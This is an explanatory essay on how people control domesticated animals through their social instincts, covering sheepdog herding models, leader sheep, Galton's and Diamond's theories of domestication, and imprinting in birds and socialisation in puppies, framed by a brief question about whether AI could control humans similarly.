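# How humans control domesticated animals through their social instincts, and whether AI could control people the same way

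## What it means to control an animal by social means

People control domesticated animals partly with physical equipment, such as fences, ropes and bits, and partly by using behaviour that the animals evolved for dealing with other animals. Herding with a dog relies heavily on this evolved behaviour. In March 2010, in a five-hectare field in South Australia, a handler told a Kelpie, an Australian working dog, to "bring them home", and gave her very little guidance after that. The dog brought 46 merino ewes to the gate. *Solving the shepherding problem* (Strömbom, Mann and colleagues, 2014) describes three such trips on separate days, using data from satellite trackers on the dog and every sheep. The ewes averaged 52 kilograms and together weighed about 2.4 tonnes, so the dog could not have pushed the flock anywhere. She was most often about ten metres from the middle of the flock, and she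 rarely went close, because a dog that goes close splits the group.

Sheep can scatter. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions* (Early, Aalders and colleagues, 2020) covers 48 filmed runs at a herding competition in New South Wales, with 14 or 16 sheep in each. A lone sheep broke away from the flock about three times a minute. A dog can chase one stray sheep, but it can't chase a whole flock running in different directions.

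The sheep's own response to danger stops the flock from doing this. A sheep that sees a predator moves towards the middle of the group, where another sheep is more likely to be eaten instead. The biologist W. D. Hamilton named this the "selfish herd" in 1971, and the Australian ewes did head for the centre as the Kelpie approached. Strömbom and colleagues point out that a sheepdog keeps the group together and moves it as a whole, whereas a predator usually tries to split it up and isolate one animal. The response that protects sheep from predators therefore also lets one person with one dog move a whole flock through a gate.

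Social means control an animal through its evolved responses to companions, parents, rivals or predators. Material means are physical devices and alterations to the body, such as fences, bits, ropes, weapons and castration. This use of "social" is broader than the everyday one. It includes responses to predators because sheep react to a wolf by moving closer to other sheep.

Manipulation means getting an animal or person to act by triggering a response that bypasses or misleads their judgement of their own interest. Some social control is manipulation, but probably not all of it.

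### Five ways to move a sheep, or stop one

A fence is clearly a material means of control, because it would stop a rolling barrel about as well as it stops a sheep, and it works on an animal that has never met another of its kind. It also isn't manipulation, because it takes options away without giving the sheep a wrong idea about any of them. But fences are often present in cases that look purely social. The dogs that Early and colleagues filmed were working in yards, where a sheep that bolted could not go far.

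A whip is also a device. When it lands, it works through pain, which an animal will avoid whether it comes from a whip or a thorn bush. A whip that is only raised is harder to classify. A horse may speed up because it has learned that a blow follows, or because something has moved suddenly at the edge of its vision. If the sudden movement frightens it, the whip works partly by triggering the horse's response to predators. In either case, a horse that hurries to avoid a real blow has judged its interest correctly, so "coercion" is a better word for this than "manipulation".

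A bucket of grain fits neither category well, because hunger isn't a response to companions or predators and the bucket doesn't constrain the sheep. It is closer to a reward. It also needs a different sort of sheep from the sort a dog needs. *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem* (Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud, 2026) makes this point about automated herding, where methods that copy sheepdogs need animals that move away and methods that copy leaders need animals that follow. With a flock, however, the bucket's effect becomes partly social, because not every sheep has to see the grain. *Traveling pulse emerges from coupled intermittent walks* describes groups of two to eight merinos in which one sheep walking off was enough to set the others walking after it. A farmer with a bucket may be attracting one sheep with food and moving the rest through their tendency to follow. Whether this amounts to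 manipulation depends on whether the bucket contains grain. A sheep that walks up to a full bucket gets what it came for, while an empty bucket on the ramp of a slaughterhouse lorry works only because the sheep wrongly expects food.

The sheepdog is the clearest case of control by social means, and a fairly clear case of manipulation. Sheep bunch and move off as if an attack were coming, yet Early and colleagues saw no dog bite a sheep in any of the 48 runs. The threat is not completely empty. Judges at these competitions can disqualify a dog for biting, so handlers have a reason to bring dogs that don't, and Early and colleagues cite older work in which the sheep with the highest level of the stress hormone cortisol had just been bitten by a dog. But a ewe that stands her ground will not be eaten. Manipulation also doesn't have to leave the animal worse off. The filmed stretch of the course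 ended at a pen beside the race, a narrow passage of the kind where Australian farmers give sheep their medicine. The medicine may well be good for the sheep, but they don't go in to get it.

A hand-reared lamb follows the person who feeds it much as it would have followed a ewe. This is social control, because it relies on a lamb's response to its mother, but it is much less obviously manipulation. The lamb is right to follow as long as the person feeds and protects it, but not on the day the person leads it to slaughter, even though it may behave exactly as before.

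Mustering cattle by helicopter is also control by social means under the definition above. Australian cattle stations already do this, and *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement* looks ahead to autonomous drones doing the same job. Although a helicopter is a physical device, it doesn't touch the cattle, which move because they run from it. The classification depends on which of the animal's responses makes it move, whatever device the person uses.

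### Taming an animal and domesticating a population

Tameness is an individual animal's tolerance of people, whether acquired in its lifetime or inherited. Domestication is change in a population over generations of living and breeding under human influence. Specialists still disagree about what counts as domestication. Some accounts emphasise human control over breeding, while others include any population that has evolved to fit surroundings people made. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses how the term should be defined.

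An animal can be tame without being domesticated. The Victorian scientist and traveller Francis Galton collected examples in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1863). In 1770, a man in northern Canada had two young moose so tame that they followed his canoe along the river bank and came up to be petted whenever he landed. A Shetland fisherman reared a seal from a pup. It lived around his hut and caught its own fish, but it grew large and bad-tempered and began to snap at strangers. The fisherman dropped it in a stormy sea far from home, but it returned a day or two later. Neither case led to a domestic breed. According to Jared Diamond's *The Third Chimpanzee* (1992), princes from the Assyrian kings to the nineteenth-century maharajahs hunted with tame cheetahs, all of which had to be caught in the wild. Even zoos could not get cheetahs to breed until 1960.

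The reverse also occurs. The Spanish fighting bull comes from thousands of years of domestic breeding, and nobody would call it tame.

Most social means of control act on a particular animal at a particular moment, while domestication changes the kind of animal being controlled.

### How the wild ancestors lived

Sheep, cattle, horses and dogs all descend from animals that lived in groups, though the groups differed a good deal. Sheep come from the Asiatic mouflon, which people in the Near East domesticated roughly 11,000 to 10,000 years ago. Mouflon ewes live in flocks with their young, while adult rams spend much of the year in separate groups and compete for rank in the mating season.

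Cattle come from the aurochs, a large wild ox that people began to domesticate at about the same time, also in the Near East. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627, so any account of its social life is partly guesswork, based on old descriptions and on cattle that live half-wild today. Probably the cows and calves stayed together in herds, and the bulls spent much of the year alone or in small groups.

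The wild horses that people domesticated in Central Asia about 5,500 years ago are also extinct, so researchers usually study feral horses instead. Feral horses live in bands, typically of one stallion with several mares and their foals, and the same mares may stay together for years. Young males leave and form their own bands.

Dogs descend from wolves, which hunted animals like the ancestors of the other three, and they joined people at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. A wolf pack is usually a breeding pair and their offspring from the last few years, who hunt together and help to feed the pups. Herding with a dog draws on the evolved behaviour of two species, because the dog works with the shepherd as a partner and the sheep respond to the dog as a predator. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes this as a chain of control, in which the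 person gives short commands, the dog takes up positions, and the flock responds to the dog.

### Galton's conditions

To explain why these species became domestic when so many others did not, Galton noted that people all over the world catch young wild animals and keep them as pets. He reasoned that over thousands of years every plausible species must have had many chances to be domesticated. If a species still isn't domestic, the obstacle must lie mostly in the animal.

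His 1863 paper ends with eight conditions for domestication. The animal had to be common in the wild, and the people living near it had to be hunters, who could catch it. The animal also had to be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be gregarious.

By a liking for people, Galton meant that an animal would stay with its keepers despite neglect and occasional rough treatment, when another would run away or fret itself to death. He used the love of comfort to explain why a beaten animal would come back. He estimated that every antelope in South Africa had to run for its life once every day or two. An animal that valued comfort might flee to the forest after a beating, find conditions there even worse, and return.

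Gregariousness mattered because a few herdsmen had to manage many animals. A herdsman who can see one of his oxen in a forest knows that the rest are near, and if something frightens them, they gallop off together. To him, animals without this instinct are "like a falling necklace of beads whose string is broken".

Galton published a later version in 1865 and reprinted it with small changes in *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883). There he lists six conditions, leaving out the two about the setting. He also replaces "gregarious" with "easy to tend", and explains that gregariousness is what makes animals easy to tend. He makes an exception for the cat, "the only non-gregarious domestic animal", which he says stays because it is attached to the comforts of the house.

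The cat is an awkward exception to the claim that domestication requires gregariousness. It is much less of a problem if gregariousness mainly lets people control many animals at once, since people have lived with cats for thousands of years without finding a good way to herd them. But gregariousness alone is clearly not enough for control. Galton's own examples include the reindeer of the Sami in northern Scandinavia, which live in herds but had to be lassoed for milking. When the reindeer moved between the mountains and the sea, the people had to follow them.

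Galton admitted that he relied largely on recollections he had not had time to check, and on letters from other travellers. He also based his list of conditions on animals that were already domestic, so it is not surprising that those animals fit it. His claim that nobody set out to domesticate anything has held up better, at least for sheep and cattle, which archaeologists now suspect became domestic through a long involvement with people that no one planned.

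### Diamond's claim about hierarchy

Galton also wrote, almost in passing, that the elephant submits abruptly and permanently to the man who first defeats it, and that the horse shares this trait to some degree. More than a century later, Diamond developed a similar idea into a general theory.

The theory rests on dominance, a relation between two animals in which one regularly yields to the other, usually over food, space or mates. Diamond argues that most domesticable species, with exceptions such as cats and ferrets, must live in herds. Lower-ranking herd members instinctively submit to higher-ranking ones, and in his account they can transfer this behaviour to people, who take the top rank. He says that mouflon have this instinct and North American bighorn sheep do not, and that this is why Native Americans never domesticated the bighorn. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) he counts 148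 species of large wild plant-eating mammals, of which people domesticated 14, and lists the right social structure as one of six requirements for domestication.

Galton's point that oxen stay together leaves open how an ox regards the herdsman. Diamond's claim goes well beyond this, because it implies that the animal treats a person, in at least some respects, as a high-ranking member of its own kind. If so, a horse should give way to its rider with something like the signals it gives to a higher-ranking horse, and the rider's control should depend on rank rather than on what the horse has learned about pressure and food. Comparing mouflon with bighorn can't settle whether this is true, because the two differ in other ways, and so did the people who lived alongside them.

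The claim also can't apply to all social control, even if it is right about horses. The ewes in South Australia moved away from the Kelpie as they would from a predator, and they are very unlikely to have seen her as a senior ewe.

People arguing about artificial intelligence often use human power over other species as a model of what more capable machines might do to us. Humans hunted some animals to extinction, cleared the land that others lived on, and kept a few, which they learned to control. Only keeping and controlling animals depended much on the animals' social instincts.

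## Steering a flock through fear, flocking and leaders

A sheep's flight distance is how close a dog can come before the sheep moves away. A dog farther away than this has no effect on the sheep, and one that comes much closer may start a panic, so a sheepdog does much of its work near that distance. Taming shortens the flight distance, and a hand-reared lamb may have almost none, which makes it easy to lead but very hard to drive.

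How soon a sheep runs from a dog also depends on where the rest of the flock is. Andrew King of the Royal Veterinary College in London and his colleagues studied this with the 46 ewes and the Kelpie from South Australia, and Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior* reported their results in 2012. They compared the satellite tracks with several mathematical models of how sheep might react. The ewes held their ground until the dog came near a midpoint among the neighbouring sheep, which did not fit a model in which each sheep starts running once the predator comes within a set distance of it. *GPS enabled sheep*, an article on a website for walkers, gives 70 metres as the distance at which the ewes reacted, but that is probably best taken as a figure for this flock and this dog.

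In all three trials the ewes jostled for places in the middle, as Hamilton's selfish-herd idea predicts, so the flock tightened although no sheep was trying to tighten it. The ewes may have known the dog, and it wasn't going to attack them, which weakens the evidence, but King's group thought the response was consistent enough for the dog to stand in for a real predator. Familiarity with the dog would make the result more useful to a shepherd, who needs sheep to keep bunching after years with dogs that don't attack.

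### Collecting strays and driving the flock

Bunching doesn't explain how the dog gets the flock to a gate. Strömbom and colleagues tried to explain this with a computer model, in which simulated sheep and a simulated dog each follow a few rules. At every step, a sheep adds up five arrows, each with its own weight, and moves one metre in the direction of the total:

new direction = 2 × (away from sheep that are too close) + 1.05 × (towards the middle of its nearest neighbours) + 1 × (away from the dog) + 0.5 × (the way it was already going) + 0.3 × (a random direction)

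The arrow with weight 2 applies only when another sheep is within two metres. The arrows towards the neighbours and away from the dog apply only when the dog is within 65 metres. If the dog is further away, the sheep grazes and only occasionally takes a step.

Most of the steering comes from two weights, 1.05 for the arrow towards the neighbours and 1 for the arrow away from the dog. If the dog goes round to the far side of a stray sheep, both arrows point towards the flock, and the sheep goes back with a combined weight of 2.05. If the dog instead gets between the stray and the flock, the arrows oppose each other and leave only 0.05 in favour of rejoining, so what the sheep does depends largely on chance and its previous direction. Once the flock is tight, the arrows towards the middle roughly cancel out because sheep on opposite sides head in opposite directions. That leaves the push from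 the dog, which points much the same way for every sheep.

The dog switches between two jobs depending on how spread out the flock is. If any sheep is too far from the flock's centre, the dog heads for a point just behind the furthest one, on the side away from the flock. Strömbom and colleagues call this collecting. Otherwise, the dog heads for a point behind the whole flock, on the side away from the gate, which they call driving. The dog moves 1.5 metres for every metre a sheep moves, but it stops if it gets too close to any sheep, because the real Kelpie rarely went close.

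"Too far" has an exact value in the model:

threshold = r × N^(2/3)

Here N is the number of sheep and r is the distance at which two sheep start to push apart. The radius of a flock packed into a perfect circle would grow with the square root of N, and the slightly larger power of 2/3 allows for less regular shapes. For 46 sheep, N^(2/3) is about 12.8. Strömbom and colleagues set r at one metre when they matched the model to the Australian flock, so the simulated dog stopped driving whenever a sheep was more than 12.8 metres from the centre. With r at two metres, their usual setting, the threshold would be 25.7 metres.

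In the simulations, flocks of different sizes started scattered over one quarter of a square field, and the dog had 8,000 steps to bring them to the opposite corner. The dog's success depended heavily on how many neighbours each sheep took into account. When each sheep headed for the centre of a group of neighbours that made up at least about 53 per cent of the flock (about 25 neighbours in a flock of 46), the dog succeeded in every run. Below that level, the success rate fell in flocks of more than 30, and the dog rarely succeeded when each sheep attended to only a few others. Such sheep settle into several separate groups, and chasing one group does not join it to the others.

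The simulated dog also wove from side to side behind the flock, although the model had no rule for weaving. It wove because sheep drifted out on one flank while it was fetching strays from the other. Earlier models included weaving as a rule and usually needed several dogs to herd more than about 40 sheep, whereas a single real dog can herd 80 or more.

In her three trials, the Kelpie behaved much like the simulated dog. Both kept about the same distance from the flock's centre and divided their time similarly between the driving and collecting positions. This is good evidence that switching between driving and collecting is enough to produce the dog's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the Kelpie works by estimating how far the furthest sheep has strayed. The trials involved one experienced dog and one flock, and Strömbom and colleagues chose the settings so that the simulation would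 resemble them. The model also makes each sheep react to the dog at a fixed distance, a rule that King's group had already found did not fit, although King worked on both studies.

The requirement that each sheep take account of half the flock is harder to justify, since animals in most other flocking models respond to a few close neighbours. Strömbom and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the real ewes headed for the centre of the whole flock when the dog first approached. That seems a fair answer for 46 sheep in an open field, but it is less convincing for several hundred, where a sheep in the middle can see little except other sheep.

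In *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock*, Ranganathan, Guo and colleagues (2022) simulated a dog that chose its movements to bring the flock nearer the target, keep it compact and stay roughly behind it. They gave the dog no rules about strays. With a small flock, a fast dog did best by sweeping back and forth behind the sheep. A slower dog did better by circling the flock, which held it together but moved it slowly. With a very large flock, the dog did best from the inside, surrounded by sheep that kept their distance from it as the group moved. Two quite different methods therefore produced this weaving, so it probably has more to do with the geometry of the task than with how people bred or trained the dog.

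The dog looks for what handlers call the balance point, which *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* describes as the spot on the flock's edge from which the dog's influence best lines up the flock's movement with the intended direction. If the dog moves to the left of that spot, the flock swings to the right. A handler can therefore turn the flock just by telling the dog which way to go round.

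### Why five sheep are harder than fifty

A dog that can bring in fifty sheep may struggle with five. A lone sheep runs from a dog, and a sheep in a large flock runs toward the middle, but a group of five barely has a middle. Its members keep switching between following the others and fleeing alone. Sheepdog trials, in which dogs and handlers compete at working small groups of sheep, make use of this difficulty. The dog has to move the group as a unit and also split it in two, which handlers call shedding.

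In *Controlling noisy herds* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), Chakrabortty and Bhamla used films of these trials to work out how the dogs manage it. In 21 videos, they recorded whether each sheep was facing towards the dog, away from it, or to its left or right. They describe two stages. The dog first nudges the standing sheep gently until they all face away from it, then presses harder to make them walk. The researchers' own summary, Bhamla Lab's *Controlling Noisy Herds*, reports that in 82 per cent of cases the sheep moved only after the whole group was facing the right way, and that in 83 per cent of cases a moving group halted when one sheep turned off course.

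The dog may have less control over the nudging stage than that suggests. According to Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’*, the dog waits until the sheep, turning at random, face the right way, and then chases them immediately. Bhamla compares this to raising a sail only when the wind is blowing where you want to go. The simulations support an explanation between nudging and waiting. More pressure from the dog made the sheep line up sooner but didn't keep them lined up, because that depended on how often they turned at random.

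Handlers call how threatening the dog seems to the sheep "pressure", whether the dog is approaching, barking or staring. Light sheep respond to very little pressure and panic easily, while heavy sheep resist until the dog confronts them from the front. Chakrabortty and Bhamla quantified both ideas in a model where, at any moment, a sheep turns at random, copies another sheep's direction, or reacts to the dog. Pressure is how readily a sheep facing the dog reacts to it, divided by how readily it copies another sheep. Lightness is how readily a sheep standing side-on to the dog reacts, compared with one facing it. A lightness of 1 means the two react equally, and 0 means the side-on sheep ignores the dog. The dog doesn't affect a sheep that already faces away, because that sheep has no reason to turn.

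These rules help explain why light sheep are easier to herd. A light sheep that has turned side-on still reacts to the dog, so it keeps turning until it faces away. All five sheep soon face away and mostly stay that way. A heavy sheep stops reacting once it is side-on, so heavy groups tend to stand sideways together and face away from the dog only now and then. The films showed both patterns.

To split the group, the handler comes in from the side opposite the dog, and they try to get three sheep facing one way and two facing the other, all side-on to the dog and handler. A light sheep that turns away from the dog then faces the handler, panics and turns again at random. Heavy sheep stand side-on between the two and copy one another, so the group swings left and right roughly together, and each swing gives the dog and handler a brief chance to split it. But extremely heavy sheep respond too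 little, and in the simulations splitting was easiest at a lightness of about 0.1.

Chakrabortty and Bhamla also tested whether the sheep's wavering could be useful. They compared their sheep, which respond to one thing at a time, with simulated sheep that average all the influences around them. When the sheep rarely turned at random, the averaging sheep reached the target faster. With ten times as much random turning, the averaging sheep never arrived, while the wavering sheep arrived slowly. The averaging sheep also never split, probably because animals that all blend the same influences end up facing much the same way. The wavering helped only if the dog kept the turning and walking stages separate. When the simulated sheep turned and walked at the same time, they wandered off in all directions and the dog lost them.

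Trials differ somewhat from farm work, however. *My Kingdom for a Barking Dog!*, a history of the sport, says that trialling began in Britain in 1873 and that some critics soon complained that the collies' style made them less suitable for practical shepherding, while others objected that the courses did not reflect daily farm work. Some of the careful waiting in the films may therefore be a style that people have trained for competitions. The difficulty with small groups probably extends beyond trials, since sheep don't adapt their behaviour to a competition.

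The researchers used the sheep's wavering to design the Indecisive Swarm Algorithm, a way of steering groups of robots. At each step, a robot chooses a single source of direction. It either moves away from the controller, which acts as the dog, or copies one other robot. Georgia Tech's *Sheepdogs Reveal a Better Way to Guide Robot Swarms* explains the advantage with the example of a smoke-filled room where only one person can see the exit and the others don't know who it is. Averaging everyone's guesses would give that person's guess little weight, but the right direction can spread if each person briefly follows someone and then switches to someone else.

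In simulations, 50 robots that switched in this way followed a set path even when the controller's influence was weak. Robots that averaged everything went wide of the path unless the controller's influence was strong, and robots with fixed leaders tended to split into clusters. Unlike the simulated sheep, these robots did not panic or turn at random, so the result is mainly about engineering and adds little to the evidence about real flocks.

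### A trained sheep at the front

Besides driving a flock with a dog, a person can lead it by controlling one sheep that the others follow. In central Italy and parts of western Europe, shepherds have used a guide wether, a castrated male that walks at the front. Shepherds in Abruzzo, east of Rome, say that after castrating the animal they put a short woollen rope round his neck, walk him like a dog, and teach him to respond to touch. They use these material means on only one animal. The rest of the flock follows because sheep generally go wherever the leading group goes.

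Toulet, Gautrais and colleagues (2015), in *Imitation Combined with A Characteristic Stimulus Duration Results in Robust Collective Decision-making*, measured how reliably one trained sheep can do this. At a research farm in the south of France, they fitted ewes with remote-controlled vibrating collars. When a collar vibrated, a yellow panel went up at the edge of the field and delivered a handful of corn. After two weeks, they picked the three ewes that had gone to the panel every time. They also showed the rising panel, without corn, to 200 other ewes until they no longer looked up when it moved.

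In each trial, the researchers put one trained ewe into an arena 50 metres square with untrained ewes, let the group graze for 20 minutes, and then set off her collar. The whole group followed her in all 15 trials with groups of 8 and all 15 with groups of 16. In groups of 32, every sheep followed in 18 of 24 trials, and none did in the other six. In twelve further trials without a trained ewe, groups of 32 ignored the panel, so the sheep in the other trials had been following the ewe rather than seeking corn.

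Toulet and colleagues left out six other trials with groups of 32 because the trained ewe had not walked to the panel as she should have. In one she never set off, in two she stopped on the way, and in three she did something else, such as going to the wrong panel first. Leaving these trials out is reasonable in a study of how followers behave, but a shepherd would also count them as failures, which lowers the success rate for the largest groups to 18 out of 30.

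The all-or-nothing result arises because a sheep is more likely to set off when more of the others are moving, and less likely when more are standing still. The sheep don't have to agree on what to do. The trained ewe attracts followers only while she is walking. Once she stops at the panel, she adds to the number standing still, so the group's response depends on whether another sheep starts following her before she gets there.

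Toulet and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. If m sheep are moving and s are standing, the rate at which another one joins in, per second, is

90.1 × m^2.5 ÷ s^2

With one ewe walking and 7 standing, the expected wait for the first follower is about half a second. With 15 standing it is two and a half seconds, and with 31 it is nearly 11 seconds, by which time the ewe may have reached the panel. But if one of the 31 follows, the expected wait is under two seconds for the next and about half a second for the one after that, so whether the group moves depends, in effect, on whether a first sheep follows.

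They used the formula to estimate what would happen in groups they had not tested. A split is most likely at about 64 sheep, though the chance is still only around one in five. In larger groups, a single ewe would usually fail to move the others unless she had further to walk and so kept moving for longer. A second ewe trained to go makes a great difference. By their calculation, two will take a group of 32 with them even if a third ewe has been trained to stay. One ewe trained to go does nearly as well against two trained to stay as against none, because a sheep trained to stay looks like any other sheep standing still. This would suit a shepherd with a guide wether, because the shepherd wants the flock to move and the wether can keep walking for as long as necessary.

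The trained ewes had no special standing in the flock that would explain their influence, and ordinary sheep don't seem to need any to lead. In small flocks that graze undisturbed, the sheep take turns leading. The sheep in front determines where the flock goes until it stops, and a different sheep may lead the next movement. This lets the whole flock benefit from what any one sheep knows, such as where to find food or how to get out of a maze. It also lets a person steer the flock by training almost any member of it. For this kind of control, at least, the person doesn't need the top rank that Diamond's theory assigns to people.

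Some sheep do lead more than others. Dýrmundsson, Eythórsdóttir and Jónmundsson, in *Behavioural studies on Icelandic leadersheep*, describe a special strain that walks ahead of the flock even in bad weather. About 1,500 of Iceland's 480,000 breeding sheep are leadersheep, and the flocks that have them usually have only a few. The tendency to lead is strongly inherited and unrelated to sex or age. This is compatible with sheep taking turns leading in ordinary flocks. A sheep that sets off more readily than the rest and keeps going will often be in front, and the French experiments suggest that the others need little more than that to follow.

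### Where herding breaks down

Herding saves a great deal of labour when it works. According to Shikano, a pastoral family living entirely on its goats and sheep would need considerably more than 100 of them to get enough calories. Shikano describes a few herders taking a large herd out in the morning and bringing it home in the evening, without fences. As with Galton's oxen, this depends on the animals staying together, and when they don't, the herders have few other ways to control them.

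Experience seems to matter as well as instinct. In recent decades some young people from French cities have become shepherds in southern France, and a number of them have taken charge of sheep that had always lived indoors or in small enclosures. The shepherds had to teach these sheep what they could eat and how to form a flock, and the sheep had to get used to dogs and people. Sheep evolved to bunch together, but evidently a shepherd can't count on a usable flock if the sheep have never had the chance to behave like one.

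Attempts to herd large flocks fail mainly because the flock splits. To cope with this, Strömbom and colleagues had the simulated dog concentrate on the 20 nearest sheep and bring in one batch at a time. With 201 sheep, it succeeded in 56 runs out of 100. When it failed, it had typically got stuck between two or more clusters. Even so, dogs working on 200 sheep brought in about 80 per cent of them on average, and a human handler could presumably have rescued many of the failed runs by telling the dog which cluster to fetch. In simulations by Ranganathan and colleagues, no strategy worked once the flock was large enough or the sheep were much faster than the dog.

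A dog can lose control of a flock by frightening it too much, and small flocks are more likely to fail this way. When Chakrabortty and Bhamla extended their model to different group sizes, a small group held together only within a narrow range of threat, between grazing and headlong flight. This fits with the footage from Early and colleagues, in which a single sheep kept bolting from fairly small flocks. Large groups held together over a much wider range, but they too broke up when the threat became extreme, as it might with an untrained dog or a real attack.

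### Whether fear of a predator is social

Fear of a predator may not seem like a social response. A sheep alone in a field will run from a dog, and the threat doesn't even have to be an animal. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* describes the Robot Sheepdog Project, in which a robot moved a flock of ducks around a circular enclosure. A ceiling camera tracked the birds, and the robot advanced on them from the side opposite the goal. The ducks can't have had any social relationship with the robot, and one could reasonably say that they were avoiding a hazard, as they might avoid a falling branch.

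Fear alone is a poor way to steer a group, because each animal runs directly away from whatever frightened it, and animals standing in different places run in different directions. Without the term that draws each sheep towards its neighbours, the simulated flock of Strömbom and colleagues would fan out in front of the dog, which would have to chase the sheep one at a time. The threat gets the sheep moving, and their response to one another keeps them together. Driving a group is therefore social control even in the narrow sense of working through an animal's behaviour towards its own kind. Driving a single sheep is social only in the broader sense that includes behaviour towards predators, and could reasonably be called coercion or deception instead.

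Leading a flock with one of its own sheep can still be manipulation, even though the flock is responding to another sheep. Following a sheep that sets off is usually sensible, since she may have noticed food or danger, and a sheep that stays behind ends up alone. In French experiments, as many as 31 sheep followed a ewe across a field when she was heading for a handful of corn. They came to no harm and were probably calmer than a flock driven by a dog, but they had misjudged what they would gain by following her.

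Heavy sheep and tame lambs suggest that sheep do learn, to some extent, to ignore dogs that never attack and leaders that take them nowhere useful. But a sheep that runs from a harmless dog loses only a little grazing and some energy, while one that fails to run from a dangerous dog may die. Following a badly informed companion is also much less dangerous than being alone when a predator turns up. As long as failing to respond is so much worse than responding needlessly, a sheep does better to respond too often than too seldom, and a shepherd can go on using the response for years.

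## Early bonds with people and foster mothers

An early bond ties a young animal to a particular companion or kind of companion, whereas sheep will run even from a dog they have never met. A person who is there when the animal is the right age can take the usual companion's place. The animal then stays close of its own accord, so the person may not need a dog, rope or fence to keep it, at least while it is young.

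### What a gosling learns

The best-known examples are geese. In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), Konrad Lorenz describes a greylag gosling that he kept with people and away from other geese for more than a week, then gave to a turkey hen. The gosling soon used the hen for warmth, and for two weeks it followed her whenever Lorenz was out of sight. If he walked near, it left her and followed him. He tested this only three times, for about a minute each, to avoid training the gosling to follow him. Once it needed less warming, it left the hen and waited near his front door for a person to come out.

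Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, called this learning imprinting. He thought it differed from ordinary learning in several ways. It happened only in a short period of life, a few hours for a partridge chick, and nothing could reverse it. The bird also learned a species rather than an individual, so the gosling at the door was waiting for any human being. And a bird could learn the target of a behaviour long before it could perform it. Lorenz once had a pair of greylag geese hatch the eggs of a Muscovy duck. The ducklings left their foster parents at seven weeks and lived normally with other Muscovies, but ten months later the only drake in the brood began trying to mate with geese.

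Hand-reared animals that prefer people as mates can be difficult to breed. Lorenz mentions a male bittern at the Amsterdam zoo that had grown up with a keeper and courted people. It eventually accepted a female and reared several broods with her, but when the keeper visited, it drove her off the nest and invited him to sit on the eggs. Galton listed breeding freely among his conditions for domestication, and a hand-reared bird that prefers people may not meet that condition because it is so tame.

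Not every species can be won over like this. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* cites Lorenz's observation that newly hatched curlews would not follow a human keeper, apparently because they have an inborn idea of what a parent looks like. Domestic chicks fall in between. They will imprint on a coloured box, but they also have an inborn tendency to approach anything with a head and neck like a hen's. McCabe (2019) explains in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* that this tendency is loose enough for a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat to satisfy it.

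### When the period closes, and how far the bond can be reversed

Chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, but the period lasts a few days longer if they find nothing suitable to imprint on. In *Translational control of auditory imprinting and structural plasticity by eIF2α*, chicks reared in the dark imprinted on a moving image and its sound one day after hatching but not at four days.

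The learning can be very quick. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which chicks spent time with either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, each lit from inside. Researchers then let the chicks choose between the two and measured what share of their approach movements went towards the familiar one. Fifteen minutes of exposure produced a preference that lasted at least two days, and an hour produced one about as strong.

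The extra 45 minutes had an effect that the first test did not detect. In a further experiment, half the chicks encountered the other object on the second day, which weakened their preference for the first object. McCabe concludes that longer training made the preference more resistant to such an encounter. A person could therefore get a chick to follow them quite quickly, but the chick could still come to prefer someone else the next day.

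Chicks also go through a phase of preferring something slightly new. In one experiment in McCabe's 2019 review, chicks that had seen a red or yellow object for 15 minutes pressed a pedal to see the other colour, while those that had seen it for an hour chose the familiar one. With a real hen, this preference may lead a chick to look at her from several sides and so learn to recognise her from any angle.

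Imprinting can be reversed, contrary to Lorenz's claim. Once a chick knows one object it avoids strange ones, which helps to end the sensitive period, but it can still form a new preference. Researchers imprinted chicks on a green or blue ball and then kept them with a ball of the other colour, and after long enough the chicks preferred the second ball. Later work found that the first preference returned when the chicks spent three days alone, and a follow-up with two very different objects showed that this happened whichever object came first. Lorenz therefore still seems to have been right that the first attachment is special.

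A bond with people also doesn't have to replace an animal's bond with its own kind. Lorenz and his co-workers brought a flock of greylag geese to Austria's Alm valley in 1973, and *Juvenile Greylag Geese (Anser anser) Discriminate between Individual Siblings* reports that people have hand-raised about a quarter of its 150 birds. These goslings have contact with the flock from hatching and later pair and raise young as the others do, but they remain confident around people for life. The gosling that waited at Lorenz's door had spent its first week without another goose, which probably explains much of the difference between it and these birds.

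Conservationists have used imprinting to move birds over long distances. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* describes young whooping cranes that imprinted on people in costumes. On their first migration, the cranes followed an ultralight aircraft flown by these foster mothers. The control was almost purely social, since nobody could have fenced or physically led the cranes along the route. It also helped the birds, because they needed to learn the way.

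### The slower socialisation of puppies

A puppy is born blind, deaf and barely able to crawl, so it can't follow anyone on its first day, and its social bonds form over weeks. The socialisation period, when a puppy forms these bonds most readily, is usually estimated to last from 3 to about 12 weeks of age. Puppies tend to approach unfamiliar people between 3 and 5 weeks and become more wary after that. Unlike the gosling choosing between a man and a turkey, a puppy can become attached to its littermates, several people and a place during the same weeks.

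Much of the evidence comes from one experiment, which Freedman, King and Elliot published in 1961. *Canine Socialisation* (McEvoy, Baqueiro Espinosa and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. The puppies lived with their mothers and littermates in an enclosed field, away from people. The researchers took some of them indoors for one week, played with them and cared for them for half an hour three times a day, about ten and a half hours in total, and then returned them to the field. Six puppies had their week indoors at 2 weeks of age, six at 3 weeks, seven at 5, seven at 7 and three at 9. Five more had no such week.

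All the puppies came indoors for testing at 14 weeks. Those that had never spent a week with people avoided them, and the researchers concluded that a puppy without human contact before 14 weeks could no longer form a normal relationship with a person. They then worked with one of these puppies every day for three months, but it improved only slightly. The puppies that had met people at 9 weeks were the most attracted to the handler.

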